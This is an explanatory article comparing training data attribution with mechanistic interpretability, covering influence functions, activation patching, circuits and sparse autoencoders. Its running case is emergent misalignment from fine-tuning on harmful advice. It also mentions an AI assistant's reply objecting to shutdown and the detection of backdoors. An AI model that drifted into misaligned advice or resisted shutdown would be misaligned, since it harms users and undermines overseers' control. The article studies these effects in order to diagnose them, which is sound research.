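# When data attribution and mechanistic interpretability disagree about the same behavior

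## Two explanations of one behavior, and what counts as a disagreement

Training data attribution and mechanistic interpretability are two ways to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, changed a behavior. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the parts of the trained model that produce the behavior. The two fields developed in separate research communities, but researchers now sometimes have both kinds of explanation for a single behavior, and the explanations can point to different causes and different repairs.

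Harmful advice is a well-documented case. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and a second model graded 27.5% of the replies as misaligned. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior beyond the narrow training topic emergent misalignment. A copy trained on sound medical answers gave no misaligned replies.

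Suppose a developer finds the same behavior in its own model and asks two investigators for the cause. The first gives a data account, an explanation that names the training examples responsible, in this case 500 of them. The second gives an internal account, an explanation that names the part inside the model that produces the behavior, in this case a direction in layer 20, which is a pattern in the model's internal numbers.

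In published work, each kind of explanation has identified something that changes the behavior when researchers intervene on it. When Vetter and colleagues pushed down a single feature in layer 20 of the Gemma model as it generated its replies, the misalignment rate fell to about 1%. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had already found a "toxic persona" direction with a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the data side, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained another open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored each example for its estimated influence on misalignment. Leaving out the top-scoring fifth and retraining lowered the rate from about 45% to about 40%. Leaving out the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, and leaving out a random fifth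 hardly changed it. The Vetter and Paulo experiments used different models and graders, so the 1% and the 40% can't be compared directly.

### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in the models above. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a piece of training text. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training computes the gradient on a few examples, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller dataset, usually much shorter than the main round.

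A model processes text in a stack of layers, 42 of them in Gemma 2 9B. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a particular input. Parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations differ with every prompt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector of activations called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

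h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once the layer's attention output has gone in. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Since every layer only adds, the stream at layer 20 equals the original input vector plus a sum of contributions, and a researcher can take one contribution out and see what changes.

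A direction is a vector in a layer's activations whose strength tracks a concept or trait. "Feature" is a looser word for anything in the activations that corresponds to a concept, and the features that Vetter and colleagues steered were directions. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that someone claims carries out a behavior. Such claims can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out, for example, that a direction that reliably turns refusals on and off may be only one of several places where a model represents refusal.

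### From data to behavior

These pieces form a causal chain. The training data, the training procedure, and its random choices, such as the order of the examples, together determine the parameters. The parameters determine the model's internal mechanisms, which produce the behavior when the model is given a prompt. To study this chain, an investigator needs a behavior measure φ, a number computed from the trained model, such as the misalignment rate, that reflects how strongly the model shows the behavior.

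Data accounts concern interventions at the start of the chain. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, puts the question as how behavior would change if a group of examples "had been absent during training". The direct way to find out is counterfactual retraining: train the model again on altered data and compare the result with the original. If A stands for the training procedure, D for the data and S for the suspect examples, the quantity of interest is

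φ(A(D without S)) − φ(A(D)).

Retraining a large model for every suspect group takes too much compute, so most methods estimate this difference. An influence function, for instance, uses gradients to estimate how φ would change if one example had slightly more or less weight.

Internal accounts concern interventions near the end of the chain, on a trained model. The basic intervention is ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a component to see what changes. To ablate a unit direction v, a researcher subtracts from the activation vector h its projection onto v, which leaves h − (v·h)v. Steering adds a chosen positive or negative multiple of v to h, regardless of how much of v was already there.

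The investigator with the list can say how different training data would have changed the behavior, and the investigator with the direction can say how changing that direction would affect it now. Both can be right if, for example, the 500 examples strengthened the direction during fine-tuning and the direction now makes harmful answers more likely. Deleting the examples before training would then have prevented the behavior, and ablating the direction now would suppress it. Training data affects behavior only through the model's parameters, so some internal mechanism must exist whichever examples were responsible.

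Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the science of AI training, draw a similar line between asking why a model did something on a given input and asking why it developed the behavior at all. They consider the first question scientifically limited because its answer concerns one finished set of parameters, whereas an account of training could cover every model the process produces. That ranking is reasonable for a science of training, but less obviously right for an engineer with a misbehaving model already in use, who can still change the model's activations but not how it was trained.

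The influence of training data on a model's internal components has had the least study, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) notes that it "remains largely unexplored". An investigator who has both a list of influential training examples and a direction in the model's activations therefore often has little evidence on whether those examples produced that direction.

### When two accounts really disagree

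Two accounts disagree when they predict different results for the same intervention, measured with the same φ. A list of training examples and a direction in layer 20 do not meet that standard on their own, because the list concerns retraining and the direction concerns editing. A natural assumption to connect them is that the texts that most strongly activate the direction are also the texts that teach the behavior. The internal account then yields its own list of suspect examples. If the two lists differ, retraining without each set of examples in turn will show which account predicts better. *Concept Influence* (2026) takes a similar approach, using concepts represented inside the model to rank training examples and then checking the ranking by retraining.

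Both accounts can be correct even when the assumption connecting them is false. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Steering the features still controlled the behavior, so the steering result stands. The false assumption was that text that activates the feature also creates the behavior, and an investigator who had tacitly relied on it would have blamed the wrong documents.

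Many apparent conflicts turn out to involve different questions. For example, deleting 500 examples and retraining leaves the misalignment rate unchanged, while ablating the direction brings it near zero. These results are compatible because the remaining examples taught the same behavior, and the model produces that behavior through the direction.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed that even data attribution methods can easily give different results without any estimate being wrong, because they measure different quantities. They define an influence claim by three choices: the behavior measured, the change made to the training example, and the training process assumed to follow. They varied one choice at a time on an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the answers accurately, and the rankings of training examples changed. For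 instance, ranking examples by the effect of a single extra training step gave an order nearly uncorrelated with the one from reweighting each example very slightly and letting the model settle again.

Changing φ alone can change which training examples a behavior is attributed to. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on science questions, after corrupting the answers in some examples and the written explanations in others. When φ tracked the answer token, attribution methods found the corrupted answers well, with average precision (1 is perfect) between 0.64 and 0.94. When φ was the loss on the explanation, average precision fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. An internal account requires the same three choices, but it involves editing a component instead of changing the data, and usually no further training. Two accounts can therefore use the same φ and still differ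 in the other two choices.

Even "change this direction" is ambiguous. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which another group steered a model away from a misaligned-persona direction throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. When the group ablated the direction instead, misalignment fell. The steering result comes from one model size and a single training run per condition, so it may not generalize, but it is a reason not to treat steering away from a direction and ablating it as the same intervention.

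Sometimes the accounts address the same intervention and one estimate is wrong. For example, influence scores might predict that deleting 500 examples will halve the misalignment rate, but retraining shows no change. Influence functions extrapolate from tiny changes, so they can be wrong about a change as large as deleting hundreds of examples. In the image-classifier experiments, with all three choices held fixed, the estimated rankings drifted further from the accurate ones as the change in an example's weight grew. Li and colleagues caution that when two methods give different estimates of the same quantity, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

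Internal accounts can also be wrong. Vetter and colleagues picked candidate features that had become more active in the misaligned models and whose descriptions sounded relevant. Only 20% of these features induced misalignment when steered, and the size of a feature's rise in activity did not predict the effect of steering it. Inferring from increased activity alone that a candidate feature caused the misalignment would usually have been a mistake.

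The remaining possibility is that **both accounts hold for single changes and fail for combined ones**. Suppose two near-identical training examples each teach the behavior completely, so the misalignment rate is 30% with both examples, 30% with either one alone, and 0% with neither. Deleting one example has no effect, but deleting both lowers the rate by 30 percentage points. This violates additivity, the assumption that the effect of a group equals the sum of its members' separate effects.

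In practice, most data attribution assumes that the effects of training examples add up. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that the usual shortcut scores a group by summing its members' individual scores, which discards every interaction between them. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the individually most influential examples therefore need not make up the most influential set. The career-advice experiments hint at how far the actual effect can be from the additive prediction. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the harmful examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than all 5,900. If effects added up, 5% of the data would have produced about 5% of the effect.

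Components can stand in for each other too. When researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts sometimes make up for the loss, which is called the hydra effect. An internal investigator who tests components one at a time may then correctly report that none of them matters much individually, but miss that they matter as a group. A data investigator who tests training examples one at a time may make the same mistake.

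### The case for studying the methods together

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these fields are separate largely by historical accident. They consider three kinds of attribution: to the features of an input (such as the words of a prompt), to training examples, and to model components. Methods of each kind score every feature, example or component by its effect on the model's output. They find the same few techniques in all three.

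Data attribution and component attribution share three methods. In perturbation, a data researcher removes an example and retrains, while a component researcher alters an activation and reruns the model. When there are too many items to test this way, researchers use gradients to approximate the effect, as in influence functions for data and attribution patching for components. In linear approximation, they fit a simple model that predicts the output from which items are present, as datamodels do for training examples and COAR does for components. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fields differ mainly in what they examine, and that they should share solutions to common problems such as heavy computation and results that vary between runs. They also see techniques that one field could borrow from another. For example, second-order gradient information is common in data attribution but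 largely untried on components.

Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that the fields have done well separately and would continue to do so. They grant that it is easier to compare data attribution with work on data selection, and component attribution with work on model pruning, when each field is viewed separately. But they reply that a meaningful unification is possible and can inspire new research. That seems fair, at least for methods.

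Shared methods do not tell an investigator what to do with two conflicting answers. Zhang and colleagues leave for future research the question of when different types of attribution "support or contradict one another". Gradients with respect to parameters and gradients with respect to activations use the same calculus but describe different interventions. A high score for an example therefore cannot be compared with a high score for an attention head until someone specifies what each score predicts. Methods that share a technique also share its weaknesses. COAR estimates the effect of removing a set of components by adding their scores, as the usual data methods do for examples, so two accounts built this way can agree because both ignore interactions.

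Checking a data account also takes far more computation than checking an internal one. Vetter and colleagues could try around 30 candidate features on each model by steering the existing model. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 new models for every filter they tested, to average out differences in starting values and data order. With the same resources, an investigator can usually test an internal account much more thoroughly than a data account of the same behavior.

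## Estimating which training examples mattered

Testing each of the 5,900 career-advice examples by counterfactual retraining would take 5,900 training runs. The best-known substitute is the influence function. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to the study of outliers in linear regression, where a single bad data point can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017.

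### Deriving the influence function

The derivation below follows *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024). A score here is the estimated change in φ from removing a training example. If φ is a misalignment rate, a negative score means the example made the model more misaligned.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on example z. Training on N examples minimizes the average loss

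J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ)

and, for now, suppose that it reaches a unique minimum θ*.

The first step is to change the weight of one training example, z_m, from 1 to 1 + ε. Setting ε = 0 leaves the training objective J(θ) unchanged, and setting ε = −1 removes the example. The new parameters θ(ε) minimize J(θ) + (ε/N) L(z_m, θ).

The second step finds how far the minimum moves. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

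∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇L(z_m, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + (1/N) ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction. Solving for dθ/dε and extending the result in a straight line to ε = −1 gives the estimated shift in the parameters:

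θ(−1) − θ* ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).

The last step uses the chain rule to turn the shift in parameters into a change in φ:

Δφ ≈ (1/N) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).

Without z_m, the parameters move in the direction that raises the loss on z_m. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move in each direction. They move little where the loss on other examples would rise quickly, and a long way where it is nearly flat.

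Many papers use the opposite sign. For instance, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the effect of adding a training example.

### A three-number example

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2. Training then sets θ to the mean, 4. Let φ be θ.

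Removing 9 lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, so the true change is −2.5. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, the Hessian is 1 and N is 3, so the influence function gives an estimate of −5/3, or about −1.67.

The gap comes from extending a straight line along a path that curves. With weight 1 + ε on the 9, the exact mean is

θ(ε) = 4 + 5ε/(3 + ε).

The denominator is the total weight of the data, so it shrinks as the 9 loses weight. The other two numbers then count for more, and each further reduction moves the mean by more than the last. The influence function keeps the total fixed at 3, so its estimate falls short of the true change by a third here, though it would fall short by only a thousandth with 1,000 numbers. If a fifth of the numbers were removed at once, the summed estimates would fall short by a fifth, which is a mild version of the group effects covered later.

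The estimates still rank the data points correctly, because each estimate is two-thirds of the true change. Removing 1 changes the mean by +1.5 (estimate +1.0), and removing 2 changes it by +1.0 (estimate +0.67). With neural networks, the estimated ranking isn't guaranteed to be correct.

### Choosing the behavior measure

The formula uses the gradient of φ, so φ has to vary smoothly with the parameters. φ is usually the loss on one test answer, such as a harmful reply from the model. But that loss also depends on the reply's topic, vocabulary and grammar, so a training example can score highly for teaching any of them. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding in *Concept Influence* that this measure tends to pick out examples tied to generic concepts in the question instead of the trait of interest.

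Contrasting two answers removes some of this. Sindlinger and colleagues take an example's influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtract its influence on an incorrect one, "The boy hurt herself". The influence on what the two sentences share largely cancels out. Someone investigating misalignment could do the same with a harmful reply and a sound reply to the same question.

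A misalignment rate is harder to handle because it comes from a judge's grades and has no gradient. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for data attribution, describes a workaround. The investigator samples several replies to each prompt, has a language model grade them, and weights the gradient of each reply's log-probability according to how its grade compares with the others. This comes closest to the φ in the misalignment studies, but it takes extra sampling, and any errors in the judge's grades carry over into the attribution scores.

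Even the choice of loss function can matter a great deal. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point the same way, but

∇L_cross-entropy = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds.

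When a model assigns a token 99% probability, the gradient of the token's cross-entropy loss is one hundredth the size of the gradient of its log-odds. Attribution scores computed from the cross-entropy gradient are therefore close to zero for a fact the model has learned well, even for the documents it learned the fact from.

### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 9 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 80 quintillion entries. That is too many to store, let alone invert, so every practical method replaces the Hessian with something simpler.

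Gradient similarity ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. An example's score is then the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of φ, or the cosine if the investigator normalizes the gradients to unit length. This takes one gradient per training example.

TrackStar, a 2024 method, compresses each gradient with a random projection. It then approximates the curvature from the correlations among the compressed gradients, which takes one more pass over the data. An investigator can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for new behavior measures. Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar the influence-function method that scales best to large datasets.

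K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it approximates the layer's block of the curvature matrix with two small matrices, one for correlations among the inputs and one for correlations among the gradients at the outputs. If M and P are both 4,096, the exact block would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 34 million. Inverting them takes time proportional to M³ + P³, but the inverses can be reused for every query.

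EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and uses another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each one more accurately. Grosse and colleagues used it to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. The extra pass may not always be worthwhile, since Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from it and used plain K-FAC. EK-FAC also needs more memory than simpler methods. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could run gradient similarity on a 72-billion-parameter model, but EK-FAC only on models of up to 14 billion.

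In all these methods, the investigator multiplies ∇φ by the inverse curvature once, then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient. This order makes it feasible to score millions of examples.

### Following the training run instead

Influence functions look only at the final parameters. Unrolling methods differentiate through the training run itself, so they do not need it to have reached a minimum. If example z_m appears δ_k times in the batch at step k, the estimated effect of removing it on the final parameters is

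Σ_k (η_k/B) δ_k J_(k+1→T) g_k.

Here η_k is the step size, B is the number of examples in a batch, and g_k is the example's gradient at that step. The matrix J_(k+1→T) describes how the remaining steps, up to the last step T, amplified or erased the example's effect on the parameters. If later training erased an early example's effect, that example correctly gets a small score.

A chat model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, so its final parameters may no longer be optimal for the pretraining data. Bae, Lin and colleagues point out that influence functions cannot separate these stages. Their method, SOURCE, handles them by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It takes about as much compute as running EK-FAC once for each saved checkpoint, and they used six checkpoints.

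MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It reloads the training run's saved states in reverse order and passes the gradient of φ back through every step. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the investigator has to repeat it for each new φ. For a single behavior, it can still be the faster option. On a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one GPU, while EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to handle many behavior measures together.

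MAGIC also requires access to the training run, which for open models such as Qwen usually limits it to one's own fine-tuning. The training must be smooth too, so that small changes in the weights given to training examples do not change the gradient abruptly. Many standard training recipes do not meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but data from those first steps then gets no score.

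### What the standard formula really estimates

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum. But developers stop earlier, to save compute or avoid overfitting, and large networks have many equally good minima. Some directions then have zero curvature, so the Hessian is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative.

The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature for standard losses, and the damping λ adds a small positive amount of curvature in every direction. The formula then always has an answer, but the answer depends on λ. In the three-number example, a damping of 1 would halve the estimate from −1.67 to −0.83.

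In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked what the repaired formula measures. They trained small networks, deleted each of 20 random examples in turn, and compared the influence estimates with three kinds of further training. On handwritten digits, the estimates were almost unrelated to the results of retraining from the original starting point, with rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.12 across five networks. When training continued from the trained parameters without the example, the correlations ranged from −0.51 to 0.58.

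The third comparison was with the proximal Bregman response function. It also starts from the trained model and raises the loss on the deleted example, but it penalizes changes in the model's other predictions and in its parameters. Here the rank correlations were between 0.52 and 0.99. *Steering by Influence* (2026) goes further, arguing that the damped formula gives the exact influence for this altered objective, so treating the formula as a rough estimate of retraining is a mistake.

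Bae, Ng and colleagues regard this as a partial defense of influence functions. If the original training stopped early, retraining without an example also changes the model by training it for longer, which obscures the effect of removing the example. They argue that the altered objective is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabeled data.

This defense is weaker when the aim is to compare an explanation based on training data with one based on the model's internals. The altered objective keeps the model close to its present state, so it reveals little about how the model got there. Grosse and colleagues, who checked their estimates against this objective, expect such estimates to miss events like the formation of complex circuits. An influence score may therefore identify examples that support a circuit now but miss the ones that led the model to form it.

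Newer estimators may still have this problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses Bayesian influence functions to detect hidden backdoors. Instead of inverting a matrix, this method samples many parameter settings near the trained one and measures how the loss on one example varies together with φ. To a first approximation, the result equals the damped formula, so the method is just as local.

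### Attraction to surface wording

In an early study, Grosse and colleagues found that influence estimates can favor training texts that share a reply's words rather than its meaning. They estimated which pretraining texts most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

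Even in the larger models, a training text had noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order brought the influence close to zero. These results date from 2023, cover only the MLP layers, and come from a search of a fraction of the pretraining data.

Plain text search has often beaten attribution methods in tests on factual questions. Sindlinger and colleagues recount how BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, outperformed TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact. They also cite a study of 7- and 35-billion-parameter models in which EK-FAC ranked a supporting document in the top 500 for only 30–55% of facts. A method that misses the document stating a fact isn't always wrong, since the model may have learned the fact from less direct evidence. Sindlinger and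 colleagues address that possibility in a controlled test, covered later.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on fictitious functions and rules, so that only documents they had written could have taught the answers. They measured recall, the share of the right documents that a method placed at the top of its ranking. With one document per function, recall was 0.70 for EK-FAC and about 0.9 for TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients. With 50 differently worded documents per function, recall fell to 0.45 for EK-FAC and below 0.1 for TRAK. TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero when they added irrelevant documents in the same format as the question. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

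Yu and colleagues reversed most of the drop by switching to the log-odds loss and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document instead of all of them. The gradients therefore did contain the information needed to find the documents, even though removing one of 50 documents that teach the same thing changes little. In one setting, the recall of gradient similarity rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the top tokens alone, 0.35 with the new loss alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all settings, the average gain ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

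The new loss also improved attribution when tested by retraining. On an older set of real-world facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained with eight random seeds, and measured how far factual accuracy fell. The drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Selecting the top tokens made little difference on these facts, so it may mainly help with documents in which only a few words state the fact.

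### How accurate the scores are

The standard accuracy test is the linear datamodeling score. The tester removes a random subset of the training data, retrains on the rest, records φ, and repeats this for many subsets. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the removed examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

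In the newest direct comparison, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, used the loss on 50 test passages as φ, and retrained 400 times.

| Method | What it uses | Main cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Final model, no curvature | One gradient per training example | Not tested |
| TrackStar | Final model, compressed gradients | One more pass over the data | 0.184 |
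| EK-FAC | Final model, layer-by-layer curvature | Two more passes and much more memory | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | EK-FAC's cost for each checkpoint | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | Every training step | Three to five training runs for each φ | 0.983 |

Ilyas and Engstrom had found a similar gap on a larger model. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate.

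MAGIC's near-perfect scores apply only to predicting how one particular run would have changed, with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. Retraining with a new random seed adds variation that no ranking can predict, which a later section covers.

EK-FAC can be useful despite its low score of 0.257. Random subsets mostly contain unimportant examples, so their effects are small and hard to rank. Yu and colleagues measured a 30% drop in accuracy for standard EK-FAC, which suggests that the top of a ranking can still be informative. It would be unwise to read much into the difference between the 50th and the 500th example, or to treat the scores as predicted effect sizes. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the EK-FAC and TRAK predictions to plot them on the same graph as the true values.

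Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. This will often be MAGIC for misalignment that appears in fine-tuning, where the developer has the training run and one main φ, and usually EK-FAC or TrackStar for pretraining data.

### Checks before trusting a ranking

An investigator can check the sign with almost no compute by setting φ to the loss on a training example and scoring that same example. With the convention used here and a damped curvature matrix, the score must be positive, because removing an example should raise the loss on it. Ranking the same data with BM25 also takes almost no compute. If the two rankings are nearly the same, shared wording could explain the result. The investigator should also recompute the ranking with a different damping value, with the log-odds loss, and with a contrast in place of a single answer. Examples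 that stay near the top are more likely to have mattered than those that appear under only one setting.

A stronger check is to plant examples whose effect is known. Following Yu and colleagues, the investigator can add invented facts to the fine-tuning data, in several wordings and alongside similar-looking distractors, and see whether the method finds them. Quirke and colleagues provide a synthetic dataset for running this test on models too large to retrain many times. A method that passes works for facts stated in text, but it may not work for a diffuse trait such as misalignment.

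The most convincing check is to remove the top-ranked data, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same amount at random. Quirke and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text related to biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Without the random comparison, it would have been hard to tell whether 0.062 was large or just the effect of training on less data.

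## Finding the internal mechanism and checking the claim

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Many later papers have used this circuit as a test case.

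### From contrasting prompts to a circuit

The investigator starts with pairs of prompts that differ in what the behavior depends on and in as little else as possible. For IOI, the clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer. The behavior measure φ is the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. GPT-2 small's average φ over 100,000 IOI sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

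The next step is activation patching. The investigator runs the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, saving every activation, and then repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation replaced by its value from the other run. The later layers recompute as usual, and the change in φ is the component's score.

The swap can go in either direction, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the two directions test different things. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and shows whether the component was necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and shows whether it was sufficient. If either of two heads can supply the name, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the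 answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but it has roughly 32,500 connections between components, and patching them one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the scores together from two forward runs and one gradient computation:

score ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∇_a φ

where a is the activation that passes along a connection. Like an influence function, it extends a straight line from a small change to a large one, and it can be wrong for the same reason.

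The investigator then prunes the model to a circuit. ACDC automates this by starting at the output and working backward. It replaces one connection at a time with its corrupted value, and deletes the connection if the model's output probabilities shift by less than a set threshold. Mask optimization learns an on/off switch for every connection at once, balancing performance against the number of connections kept. In the benchmark *MIB* (2025), attribution methods and mask optimization located circuits better than other approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains from combining methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

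Wang and colleagues did this work largely by hand. Patching showed that three heads in the late layers wrote the right name to the output. To check that these "name mover" heads copy names in general, the team fed them other names. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Working backward, they found heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and others that detect the repetition. Together, the circuit's 26 heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

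### Features and directions as units

Heads and MLP layers are convenient units because they are already part of the architecture, but a single head can serve several functions. A direction in activation space can match one concept more closely. The simplest way to find such a direction is to take a layer's average activation over prompts that show the concept and subtract its average over prompts that don't. The investigator can then ablate the direction or steer along it, as in the work on persona directions covered in a later section.

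A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ f_i, where the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second pushes most of the f_i to zero. Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i, and f_i is that feature's strength on the current token. The investigator reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "sarcastic advice".

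That label is only a hypothesis until an intervention supports it, as the many failed candidates in the Gemma experiments showed. The dictionary also depends on choices such as its size and the penalty α. The reconstruction is never exact, so some of the behavior may lie in what the autoencoder left out.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, the investigator runs the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is the extent to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. For IOI, the score is

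faithfulness = φ(circuit) / φ(full model).

The 26-head circuit had a logit difference of about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so its faithfulness was 3.10/3.56, or 87%.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer, and the proposed circuit includes only one of them. The circuit scores 100% on faithfulness. But if the investigator removes that head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly. Wang and colleagues' completeness test makes such comparisons for many sets of components. A test that takes less compute is to ablate the circuit and run the rest of the model, as *Query Circuits* (2025) does. If the rest still does the task, the circuit wasn't necessary.

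Minimality means that the circuit has no parts it could do without.

Published circuits often fail strict versions of these tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the three criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed every test. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or 50% of the other's, hardly affected faithfulness. Still, both circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's connections, so they captured part of what the model uses for these tasks.

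### Several circuits can pass the same tests

More than one circuit may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

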